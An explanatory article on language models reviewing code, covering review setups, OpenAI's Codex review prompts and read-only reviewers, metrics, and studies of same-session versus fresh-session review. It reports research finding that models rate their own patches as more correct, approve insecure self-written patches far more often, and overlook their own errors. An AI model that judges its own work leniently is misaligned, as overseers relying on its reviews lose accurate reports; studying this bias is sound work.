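# How language models review code, and how reviewing differs from writing it

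## What code review is and what changes when a model does it

Code review means examining a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the main code. The reviewer is traditionally a colleague of the person who wrote the change. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much new code, and software teams increasingly ask them to review code too. A model may review code written by a person, by another model, or by itself earlier in the same conversation. Human programmers also reread their own code, but teams do not normally count that as the review.

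### The review cycle

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, a store that records every version. A developer who wants to change something works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that goes to review before anyone merges it into the main code. At the centre of a PR is the diff, the listing of lines that the change adds and removes. Here is a very small one, for an imaginary online shop:

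```diff
 def free_shipping(total):
-    return total > 50
+    return total >= 50
```

The minus sign marks the removed line, the plus sign marks its replacement, and the unmarked line is unchanged code shown for context. With this change, a customer whose order is exactly 50 no longer pays for shipping.

*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual code review cycle. A developer submits a change, and the team decides how urgently it needs attention. Someone gathers background, such as the affected files, related bug reports and the history of that part of the code. The reviewer then checks whether the logic is correct, whether the change follows the project's standards and whether it introduces new risks, and leaves comments. If the change is acceptable, it goes into the main code. Otherwise, the developer revises it,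 usually reruns the automated tests, and resubmits it, repeating this until the reviewer is satisfied.

In the shop example, a careful reviewer would check whether the business really means "50 or more", whether the checkout page still advertises free shipping "over 50", and whether any test covers an order of exactly 50. The answers are not in the diff, which is typical, since much of the work of review involves reading code that the change does not touch.

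According to Khan and colleagues, code review has three purposes: to catch defects early, keep the code easy to maintain, and spread knowledge through the team. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that some of this happened by accident. A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept up without planning, and people learned how the system fitted together by reading each other's diffs. Coding agents upset that balance. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop to open files, run commands and make edits. It can write a thousand lines faster than a person can read a paragraph.

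A model reviewer can read at that speed, look for defects, and comment on unclear names or duplicated logic. The third purpose is harder to hand over to a model. If a model writes the change and a model reviews it, possibly no person has read it, and the model carries nothing into its next conversation unless someone saves notes and supplies them.

A human reviewer is automatically independent of the author because they are a different person, with a different memory and different habits. When a model reviews code, its independence depends on how someone sets up the review.

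### Sessions and the context window

A session is one continuous conversation with a model. The model generates each new piece of text from the conversation so far, up to a maximum amount of text called the context window. In a coding session, this text includes the user's requests, the files the model opened, the output of commands and the model's earlier replies. The model also has general knowledge of programming from its training, but ordinary use does not update that knowledge, so the text in the window is its only record of the work in progress.

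Suppose the shop's developer tells a model that customers who spend exactly 50 are complaining. The model searches the repository, writes that no other file depends on the rule, and edits the line. The developer then types "now review this change". This is a same-session review, so the model's input contains the complaint, the search, the claim about other files, and the diff. The complaint is useful because it gives the reason for the change. But any mistake the model made earlier also appears in the input as established fact. If the search missed the wording on the checkout page, for example, nothing in the conversation would point to it.

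In a fresh-session review, the developer gives the model the diff in a new conversation and asks for a review. The model may be the same, but it no longer sees the sentence about other files, so it has to search them itself or do without that information. It might find the outdated wording, but it might equally report the new `>=` as a bug because nobody mentioned the complaint. Starting a new session removes both the author's errors and the author's reasons from the context, unless someone puts the reasons in the PR description. How these effects balance out is an empirical question. Experiments have found that a model can rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

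Users can't always tell from the screen which of the two arrangements produced a review, because that depends on what text the reviewer had in its context window. When a long conversation nears the window's limit, many tools replace the older part with a summary. Some drop the working text that a model generates before its answer but keep the answer and the edits. An agent can also start a second agent with an empty window, pass it only the diff, and report the result in the original conversation. The user then sees a single conversation, even though the review took place in a fresh session.

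### The choices that define a model review

Whenever a model reviews code, someone makes five choices, deliberately or by default. One is which session the review happens in. Another is whether to use the model that wrote the code or a different one, which would make it a cross-model review. These two choices are separate, since some tools let a user switch models partway through a conversation, and the second model then reads everything the first one wrote, including its justifications.

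The information a reviewer receives also varies. It can be the bare diff, or the diff with the complete files around it, the PR's description, the original bug report and the team's coding rules. Tools let a reviewer find more. A reviewer with only the shop's diff cannot discover the checkout page, but one that can search the repository can find it, and one that can run the program can place a test order for exactly 50 and check the price.

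The last step is the output, which may be free-form comments or a list of findings. Each finding reports one problem, gives its location in the code and explains it. The review may also include a verdict, which is the reviewer's overall judgement of the change, such as correct or incorrect. Some systems also propose a repair.

A commercial product bundles these choices. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a feature that sends a team of agents to review every PR. (Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Claude Code is its coding agent.) The company wanted depth more than speed, and it runs the system on nearly all of its own PRs. A developer who types "any bugs here?" at the end of a writing session also gets a model review, but from the model that wrote the code, in the same session and perhaps without further tool use. Results from one of these arrangements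 are weak evidence about the other. Experiments can have the same problem. If the fresh-session reviewer also gets better tools, a higher score does not show that the fresh session helped.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall measure how well a reviewer finds defects. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the review reports.

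If a change has 5 defects and the reviewer reports 4 problems, 2 of which are real, precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and recall is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The developer investigates 2 false alarms, and 3 defects go unreported.

F1 combines the two measures into a single score between 0 and 1, using the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.44

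People often write this as 44%. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is a sensible choice because it stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a reviewer that flags every line of a 200-line change with 5 defective lines has 100% recall and 2.5% precision. An ordinary average would give this useless review 51%, while its F1 is about 5%.

F1 still leaves out a good deal. It gives precision and recall equal weight, although a team that guards payment code may accept false alarms that would drive another team to switch the tool off. When defects are simply counted, a misleading error message weighs as much as a security hole. And if a change has no defects, recall is undefined, so only the reviewer's false alarms can be measured.

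Recall has a more basic problem. Measuring it requires a complete list of the real defects, which nobody has for an ordinary PR. Researchers get around this by using changes whose bugs they already know, but then finding a real bug that isn't on the list may lower a reviewer's precision.

The available tests also cover the review cycle unevenly. Khan and colleagues compared datasets from before and after researchers began to use large language models for review. Of the 31 newer datasets, 22 test some part of the step in which the reviewer examines the change and comments on it, compared with 14 of the 60 older ones. The number that test understanding a change as a separate task fell from 16 to 1. Newer datasets can still test this skill indirectly, since a reviewer often needs to understand a change to locate a bug, but a low score does not show whether the model misread the change or understood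 it and missed the defect.

### How much code AI writes, and who reviews it

No one has a reliable industry-wide figure for the share of code that models write, but some AI developers publish their own. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Before the first release of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative, partly because some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

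The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing gives a newer figure. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). "Contributions" may not mean the same as merged lines, so it is risky to infer a rise of ten points in four months from the two figures. The growth in volume is clearer. In the three months to the end of September, the average daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, as Anthropic warns, but they do give a fair idea of how much there is to review.

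Anthropic sells the model in question, so it has an interest in impressive numbers. Figures from elsewhere are lower but show the same trend. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's...* (2026) reports that more than 40% of PRs on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, began as an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

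Models now review code as well. Osmani cites GitHub's statement that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. So for most of the company's new code, the author and at least one reviewer are both Claude models.

A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that AI agents commonly review their own code. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 24 November 2026) reports that 47% of the surveyed engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. The survey had 377 respondents, of whom 325 finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and stands to gain if readers worry about agents checking their own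 work. This is a reason to be cautious about the choice of questions and the emphasis, but it isn't evidence that the percentages are wrong.

The 47% is a share of respondents, not of code. It also doesn't distinguish between set-ups. An organisation could truthfully answer yes whether it has the agent review its work before the session ends or starts the same agent afresh on every PR.

Most of these teams still have people review code. In the same survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. It seems less certain that these human reviews are thorough. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said that they understand the intent of such a change but not every detail, and 11% said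 that they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

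## How a review session runs compared with a writing session

A writing session turns a request into changed files, and a review session takes changed files and produces a list of problems, which may be empty. The same model can run both, so much of the difference lies in its instructions, what it receives and what it is allowed to change.

### Writing the change

The shop's developer asks a coding agent to let customers sort the product list by average rating. That request is only a small part of the model's input. It follows a system prompt, which contains the tool maker's standing instructions, and usually the project's own rules. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* says that Codex, the company's coding agent, takes these rules from files named AGENTS.md and places them near the top of the conversation.

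The agent searches for the existing sorting code, reads it and makes this edit:

```diff
 def sort_products(products, order):
     if order == "price":
         return sorted(products, key=lambda p: p.price)
+    if order == "rating":
+        return sorted(products, key=average_rating, reverse=True)
     return products
+
+def average_rating(product):
+    return sum(product.ratings) / len(product.ratings)
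```

The new function adds up a product's star ratings and divides the total by the number of ratings. The agent writes a test with three rated products, checks that they come out in the right order, and runs the project's other tests. All the tests pass, so the agent summarizes its work in a few lines and stops.

According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, Codex can by default read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder. It asks for permission before working outside that folder or using the network.

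Under OpenAI's standard writing prompt, the agent should also carry the task through implementation and testing, and end with either a concrete edit or a clear obstacle and a question for the user. A GPT-5.1 prompt reproduced by Tech Dev Notes has the model stop only when it is sure it has solved the problem, and run the tests closest to the change before broader ones.

These rules are sensible, but the agent bases its confidence on evidence it gathered itself. In the shop, it assumed that every product has ratings when it wrote both the code and the test. For a product with no ratings, the function divides zero by zero and the page crashes.

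### Reviewing the change

The developer now opens a PR, which automatically starts a reviewer. OpenAI publishes a recipe for this, meant for teams that can't use its hosted review service. The reviewer receives a short review prompt, the repository's name, the PR's number, a list of the changed files, and the diff with five lines of unchanged code on either side of each edit. This input doesn't include the PR's description or anything from the writing session, but the recipe puts the repository in the working folder, where the reviewer can search it.

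In the shop's PR, the reviewer finds a division and has to check whether the divisor can be zero. The diff doesn't show this, so the reviewer searches the rest of the code and finds that the shop saves each new product with an empty list of ratings, and that the catalogue page passes every product to the sorting function. The reviewer calls the function on one unrated product and gets an error. It reports the line, what triggers the crash and how it affects customers, then looks for other problems.

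The writer needed code that works for every product the shop can hold, whereas the reviewer needed to find only one product that breaks it. Someone also has to decide whether unrated products go at the top of the list, at the bottom or nowhere, but the reviewer could show that the page crashes without making that decision.

OpenAI's recipe gives the reviewer read-only access, so it can inspect files but not change them. UT Austin teaches a similar arrangement in course slides on cross-model review, where only the builder may write, and the reviewer gets a record of the change and read-only access to the repository. If the reviewer repaired the code, the repair would itself be unreviewed code. In Codex's hosted service, a user who wants a repair requests it as a separate task, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. A strict read-only setting may prevent the reviewer from running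 tests, since many test suites write temporary files.

A developer in a Codex writing session can type `/review` to start a dedicated reviewer in a separate conversation. OpenAI introduced this in September 2025, in a code change called *Review Mode (Core)*. The reviewer gets its own system prompt and a clean history, without the user's standing instructions. OpenAI said it wanted to match the conditions in which it had trained its review models and to keep the review from leaking into the writing conversation. Later source code, quoted on the undated page *Code Review*, turns off web search for the reviewer and stops it from asking the user for permissions.

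In an early version of `/review`, from September 2025, the reviewer inherited the writing session's file permissions, so it could edit files if the writing session could. Its prompt included an instruction not to generate a fix, and preventing edits in that case depended mostly on the model following instructions. According to OpenAI's later documentation, the reviewer does not change the developer's files.

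### The two sets of instructions

The short prompt in OpenAI's recipe casts the model as the reviewer of a change by "another engineer". It limits the review to actionable problems that the PR introduces, gives priority to severe ones and discourages nitpicking. The model must cite exact lines and finish with a verdict. The longer prompt in *Review Mode (Core)* adds detailed criteria for what counts as a bug. Next to the writing prompt, the instructions compare as follows:

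| | Writing prompt | Review prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Make reasonable assumptions and carry on | Report no bug that depends on unstated assumptions |
| Scope | Cover every part of the program that the feature affects | Report only problems that the change introduced |
| When to stop | When the task is complete or something blocks it | After listing every problem the author would want to fix |
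| Result | Working code | Findings and a verdict, with no full repair |

How each session handles missing information matters most in the shop example. The writer assumed that every product has ratings, and its prompt encouraged it to fill gaps like this. The reviewer isn't supposed to speculate that some products might lack ratings, and the longer prompt requires it to identify the code that the change provably affects. This rule keeps guesses out of the review, but a reviewer that followed it strictly might also leave out a real crash if the ratings came from an outside service it couldn't inspect.

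A writer can at least check whether the feature works and the tests pass, but a reviewer has no comparable signal that it is finished. Under the longer prompt, the model must continue past the first bug until it has listed every one that qualifies, and should also prefer an empty list if no problem is clearly worth fixing. A writer that returns nothing has plainly not done the job, but an empty list from a reviewer doesn't show whether it checked everything and found no fault or barely looked.

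The review prompt uses the phrase "another engineer" even if the same model wrote the code a minute earlier. A user who types "review this" in a writing session gets neither the review prompt nor a separate reviewer. Instead, OpenAI's writing prompt includes a short paragraph instructing the model to put bugs, risks and missing tests first, in order of severity. The model does this in the same conversation, with the same permissions.

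OpenAI has explained why it wants a reviewer to hold back. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers bypass a noisy tool, so they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for more reliable findings. A finding is worth reporting, in their account, when this quantity is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

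P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right. Checking the finding takes effort whether or not it is right, because someone has to read the comment and look at the code.

Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure of the crash in the shop. If the crash is real, reporting it saves 120 minutes of trouble. Checking the report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15 through distraction and lost trust. The value of reporting it is therefore 0.9 × 120 − 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 96.5 minutes. A comment about an unclear variable name, with the same 90% confidence, might save 3 minutes and take 3 to check. Its value is 0.9 × 3 − 3 − 0.1 × 15 = −1.8 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones precisely, but the formula shows why a reviewer should sometimes leave out a correct comment.

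### Reviewing the diff alone or with the whole repository

Earlier review systems mostly gave a model the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code, which is the fastest method. To find out what this method misses, Trębacz and colleagues had people evaluate reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With a default prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 identified many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

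Precision and recall rarely improve together. Trębacz and colleagues could also instruct a reviewer to report anything from only the most certain and critical problems to as many as possible. Reporting more problems raises recall but lowers precision, and reporting fewer does the reverse. A gain in both suggests that the reviewer had better information, not just a different threshold for reporting problems.

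The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers added repository access and code execution together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The human judgements are also less reliable than they seem. In a talk with the same title as the article, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain. Trębacz had more than once dismissed a Codex comment on code from their own past work, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been real bugs. A reviewer that can cite a failing run is also easier to believe, which might account for part of its advantage.

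Still, the direction of the result makes sense, and opencode, another coding agent, takes a similar approach. In its built-in review command, the model is instructed to read each modified file in full, because code that looks wrong in isolation may be correct in context, and vice versa.

Running the code can reveal bugs that reading it misses. Some coding agents check a program by mental simulation, in which the model generates a step-by-step account of what the program would do. *SolidCoder* (2026) describes how such agents can confidently approve buggy code, and replaces the simulation with execution. Its tests check properties that a correct result should have. In the shop, for instance, the sorted list should contain exactly the same products as the unsorted one. A test can check this without being given the correct order, and a crash is even easier to recognise. *SolidCoder* is about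 writing programs, not reviewing PRs, so it supports OpenAI's result only indirectly.

Giving a model access to more code does not require letting it decide every step of the review. An August article by Vaughan (2026) describes OpenCodeReview, a system from Alibaba that uses fixed program code for the steps that need no judgement and uses the model only to interpret the change. With the same underlying model, it reached 2.17 times the F1 score of Claude Code on a measure that compares the meaning of findings. It also used 5 to 15 times fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and generates. These figures come from Alibaba itself. If they hold up elsewhere, a reviewer benefits from being able to reach the relevant file, but not from having to plan the whole search itself.

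Some of the necessary information isn't in the repository. Trębacz pointed out that a reviewer often lacks access to the developer's intentions and the full runtime environment, so it still has to make calculated guesses. Teams can supply part of this information in their AGENTS.md files. OpenAI's example is a rule for certain events whose names carry a compatibility risk. Under this rule, authors keep the existing name or add a backward-compatible event. Without it, a reviewer could easily mistake a renaming for harmless tidying.

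### Why finding a fault can cost less than writing correct code

Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to produce a good answer and its ability to check one the generation-verification gap. In code, part of the argument for such a gap is logical. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) sets it out in a form that fits code review well. A claim about a program has conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true if, for every input x,

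H(x) ⇒ P(x)

In words, the program does what it should whenever the input meets the conditions. A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. In the shop, H(x) means "x is a list of products that the shop can hold", and P(x) means "the page displays x in order of rating". The writer has to make the implication true for every list, while the reviewer can refute it with one list that contains an unrated product.

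The conditions matter as much as the failure. If the shop gave each new product a starting rating, a list with an unrated product could never occur. H would be false for that list, and the finding would be a false alarm. This helps explain OpenAI's comparison, because the diff shows that the function fails on an empty list of ratings, but code elsewhere in the repository determines whether such a list can occur.

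Trębacz and colleagues argue that producing a correct change often takes a broad search and many tokens, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted hypotheses and checks. The writer in the shop had to find the right place for the feature, follow the project's conventions and produce code that fits. The reviewer started with the finished lines and could go straight to the division.

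One counterexample is enough to show that a change is faulty, but it may be very hard to find. Suppose a bug appears only when two customers buy the last item within the same fraction of a second. A reviewer could run the program thousands of times without seeing it. The reviewer's advantage also applies only to finding one fault. Under the Codex prompt, the reviewer must report every qualifying finding and give a verdict on the whole change. To declare a change correct, the reviewer has to rule out counterexamples among all possible inputs, which is the same problem the writer faced.

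A model can also be worse at critiquing work than at judging it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022) compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between better and worse answers, and critiquing an answer by explaining what is wrong with it. The study worked mainly with summaries of texts. The results suggested that even large models may detect flaws that they fail to express in a critique. If the same holds for code review, a model might correctly judge that a change is flawed without being able to name the bug. The study is too old to show what current models can do, but the distinction is still useful because a reviewer needs discrimination to reach a verdict and critique to report a finding.

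Later work has not always found that models verify better than they generate, though much of the research on self-correction assumes they do. *The Future of Facts* (2026) surveys the research and notes that dedicated verifiers improve results in mathematics and code. But one study in the survey found no gap between verification and generation on a set of factual questions, and another documented cases in which models seemed to generate better than they verified. The paper's own experiments, with invented facts, found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

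Factual questions are a poor guide to code review in one respect, because a reviewer with tools can run a proposed program, while a model that doesn't know who won an election gains little from seeing a proposed answer. A theoretical result in the survey may apply more directly to code. Huang and colleagues propose that a model's generation and verification converge when it repeatedly improves itself using its own judgements. If so, the advantage of reviewing could shrink as developers train models on work that the same models have checked.

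### What a small token budget recovers

Trębacz and colleagues tested the cost argument by varying how many tokens GPT-5.1-Codex could use as a reviewer. They measured what share of known problems in OpenAI's own code it found at each budget, separately for code written by Codex and code written by people. An earlier, strong review model had pointed out these problems in its comments, and people had confirmed them.

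The reviewer found a large share of the known high-severity problems even with a small fraction of the tokens the writer had used. Giving it more tokens mostly improved its calibration (how well its stated confidence matched how often it was right) and reduced false alarms. Much of the extra token use went toward deciding which suspected problems deserved a developer's time.

Recall was consistently lower on model-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. OpenAI suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. One possible reason is that an agent tests its work before it finishes, so the easy bugs are already gone. Another is that the writer and the reviewer were the same underlying model and might overlook the same things. The study can't separate these explanations, and only the second would give a team a reason to switch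 reviewers.

The study's main limit is that its list of problems contains only those that people had already confirmed. If a reviewer with a large budget finds a new bug, people would have to check whether the finding is right, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. This probably makes small budgets look better than they are. The list also comes from an earlier review model, so it leaves out whatever such models tend to miss. The results support the claim that a model can find many faults on a small budget, but not that it can find most of the faults in a change that way.

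In everyday use, Codex commented on 36% of the PRs that its cloud version had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written PRs. OpenAI takes this modest difference as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's code. This is a rough check, because the two groups of PRs may contain different kinds of work, and developers can act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one.

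If reviewing finds faults that the writer missed, feeding the findings back to the writer should produce better code. A July article by Vaughan (2026) describes SWE-Review, a framework by Wang and colleagues in which a model writes a change, reviews it and revises it. Vaughan reports that, in the best case, this cycle increased the share of issues resolved by 29.4 percentage points with the same coding model. The cycle also gives the writer another attempt and uses more tokens, so a fair test of the review itself would need to compare it with a writer that gets the same extra attempt and tokens but no findings.

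## Reviewing in the same session or in a new one

Asking for a review in the session where the model wrote the code takes slightly less effort than starting a new one. Whether a new session is worth the extra effort depends on how the earlier conversation affects the reviewer. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tried to measure this effect.

### What could go wrong in the author's own session

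One worry about reviewing in the same session is anchoring, where early information influences later judgements. In the shop example, the agent might have written while planning the sort by rating that the feature needed only a new sorting key. The model then generates its review from text that includes this plan, so it is likely to check points covered in the plan, such as whether the order is correct, and may miss products without ratings, which the plan didn't cover.

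A model may also treat its own output as settled, whatever it reasoned beforehand. A chat consists of alternating messages, or turns, from the user and the model. The model responds to the user's turns and builds on its own earlier ones. If it learns this habit in training, it could scrutinize a faulty function less in its own turn than in the user's. Researchers can test for this by moving the code from one turn to the other and changing nothing else.

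Reviewing in the same session also gives the model much more text to handle. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, estimates that a typical writing session takes 50,000 tokens or more, while a fresh review of the finished work takes about 5,000. Earlier studies that Song cites found that models overlook material in the middle of long inputs, and that the performance of 18 models declined as inputs got longer. An agent might read early on that the shop saves new products with an empty list of ratings, and fail to connect this with a division it writes an hour later.

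Each of these would favour a new session, so a higher score there doesn't show which of them caused it. The original session might instead score higher, because it contains what the user asked for.

### How a model rates its own patches

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) is the clearest test of whether models review their own code more leniently. The researchers used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and took programming tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. Each issue comes with tests that show whether a patch (a proposed edit) resolves it. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.

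Each model wrote a patch and rated how correct it was on a ten-point scale. The rating took place in one of three settings:

- In the same turn, a single request asked the model to write the patch and rate it.
- In a later turn, the patch appeared as the model's own previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. This is the closest to typing "now review this change" at the end of a writing session.
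- In a new context, the patch appeared inside a user's message, with no sign that the model had written it.

Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model produced it. They found this bias in every model they studied, though not every model showed it on every task.

Higher ratings alone would be a minor nuisance. If a model added one point to everything it wrote, a team could raise its threshold for approval by one point and lose nothing. What matters is whether the ratings still separate good patches from bad ones, and the study measures this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random, and call their ratings r₊ and r₋. Then

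AUROC = P(r₊ > r₋) + ½ × P(r₊ = r₋)

It is the probability that the working patch gets the higher rating, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model rates three working patches 9, 8 and 6, and two broken ones 5 and 3. The working patch scores higher in all six pairs of one working and one broken patch, so the AUROC is 1. Now suppose the model wrote the patches earlier in the same conversation and gives the first broken one a 7 instead of a 5. That patch outscores the working patch rated 6, so the AUROC drops to 5/6, or about 0.83. No threshold can separate the working patches from the broken ones, because any cut-off that accepts the 6 also accepts the 7.

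The study found a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. The model wrongly ranked about 1 in 100 pairs of working and broken patches in a new context, and 11 in 100 when it rated the patch in the same turn it wrote it. Ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. These figures appear to come from patches by GPT-5 rather than an average over all ten models.

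The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in a conversation arranged as if Claude had written them. Its AUROC was 0.99 with or without this arrangement, so the arrangement alone did little harm. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the code. But GPT-5 also judged its own patches well in a new context, so a preference for its own style can't be the whole explanation. The damage came when a model reviewed its own code in the same conversation where it had written it. Khullar and colleagues suspect that models somehow recognise their own answers, but they leave the mechanism to later work.

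Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. In a new context, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point whether the prompt said "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" or nothing about authorship. Attributing the code to "another engineer" in the review prompt may therefore help less than the clean history that OpenAI's `/review` command provides. Stated authorship can matter in other tasks. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested how often seven models abandoned an answer when given a counterargument. Labelling the counterargument as the model's own earlier output raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average. That test differs from rating a patch because the label supported an argument against the model's current answer.

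Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more tokens to reason before it rated the security of its code had no consistent effect on the bias either.

Models also rated insecure patches as less risky when the patches appeared as their own work, and they approved them more often, about five times as often in one setting.

Testing a reviewer on a fixed set of patches by other authors is convenient, but it can miss the weakness of same-session review. A same-session reviewer can look as good as a fresh one on those patches, and the weakness appears only when the model reviews what it has just written. Anyone who relies on the reviewer after such a test may therefore overestimate it.

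The study has limits. The prompts were simple, and no conversation resembled a long working session with dozens of file reads and a summary in the middle. The newest models tested date from August 2025. The models also had to produce a number or a decision, while a code reviewer normally has to name the fault.

### The self-correction blind spot

An often-quoted figure seems to show a much larger effect. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In the simplest cases, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it cannot be for lack of knowledge. Tsui expresses the gap as

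blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

For example, when errors were planted in school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time if the error was the user's and 1.9% of the time if the error was the model's own. That is a blind spot of 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%. The average blind spot over 14 models was 64.5%.

All 14 were open models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and they ran without the long reasoning that reasoning models generate before they answer. Most of the problems were mathematical, and none involved code review. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Most coding agents now run on reasoning models, so we can learn little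 about them from the 64.5% figure.

The task also differs from a review because the model wasn't asked to check its answer, only to continue from text that already contained the mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. A developer who types "review this" gives a far stronger signal to look again, so the blind spot in an explicit same-session review is probably much smaller than the headline figure.

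Tsui traces the problem to training data. This supports the idea that models learn to treat their own turns as settled. In several widely used sets of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that would mark a change of mind. In two sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of this kind cut its blind spot by 76%.

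In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Tsui took errors that three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had actually made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A new session can remove a bias, but it doesn't add knowledge. A model without the knowledge that a library function returns an empty list will miss the resulting crash in any session.

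A newer benchmark suggests that the difference persists. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) tested 12 models on 968 dialogues in which an assistant uses software tools. The models reliably identified users' errors but not the assistant's. Their performance also dropped sharply when they had to find and repair their own earlier mistakes instead of diagnosing mistakes in someone else's dialogue.

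### Cross-Context Review, before and after its correction

Song's experiment is closer to ordinary reviewing because the model had to list its findings. Song calls the method Cross-Context Review, which is essentially review in a fresh session.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts: 10 Python functions, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, 150 in total, ranging from minor to serious. For example, a function for counting business days treated Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program matched findings to planted errors by comparing their locations, wording and type.

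The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat every alternative. The second withdrew part of that claim. The F1 scores in the two versions were:

| Condition | What the reviewer received | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The artifact only | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| New session with the prompt | The artifact and the original request | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | The whole writing conversation | 24.6% | 27.1% |
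| Same session, second review | The writing conversation and the first review | 21.7% | 21.7% |

Only the score for a single same-session review changed in version 2, rising from 24.6% to 27.1%. While auditing the data, Song excluded one run because its provenance was uncertain. The stored records don't include the model's raw output, so it couldn't be checked. If the old average gave three runs equal weight, the excluded run scored about 3 × 24.6 − 2 × 27.1 = 19.6%, well below the average of the other two. Excluding it reduced the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review from 4 points to 1.5.

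The statistics changed too. Version 1 averaged its scores over three runs but tested significance on the first run alone, where the comparison with a single same-session review gave p = 0.008. Averaging the available runs gives p = 0.26, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The lead over a new session that also had the original prompt is no longer significant either.

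The fresh session's advantage over a second look in the same session remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.004). On code alone, the figures in version 1 were 40.7% for the fresh session and 31.9% for the second look. The second look reported more problems per artifact than the fresh session (5.5 against 4.5), but fewer of them were real (1.1 against 1.4). Song thinks the model tried harder by adding speculative findings. The model could also see its first review during the second look, which may have anchored it more than the writing conversation did. A team that wants a second review is better off starting a new session for it, but the data don't show that a new session beats a single review in the session where the code was written.

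Many web pages still repeat the withdrawn claim. Preprint sites keep old versions available, and a summary written from the first abstract does not change when the author posts a correction. The error is also easy to miss because the fresh session's score is the same in both versions. A page that gives 24.6% for same-session review is based on version 1.

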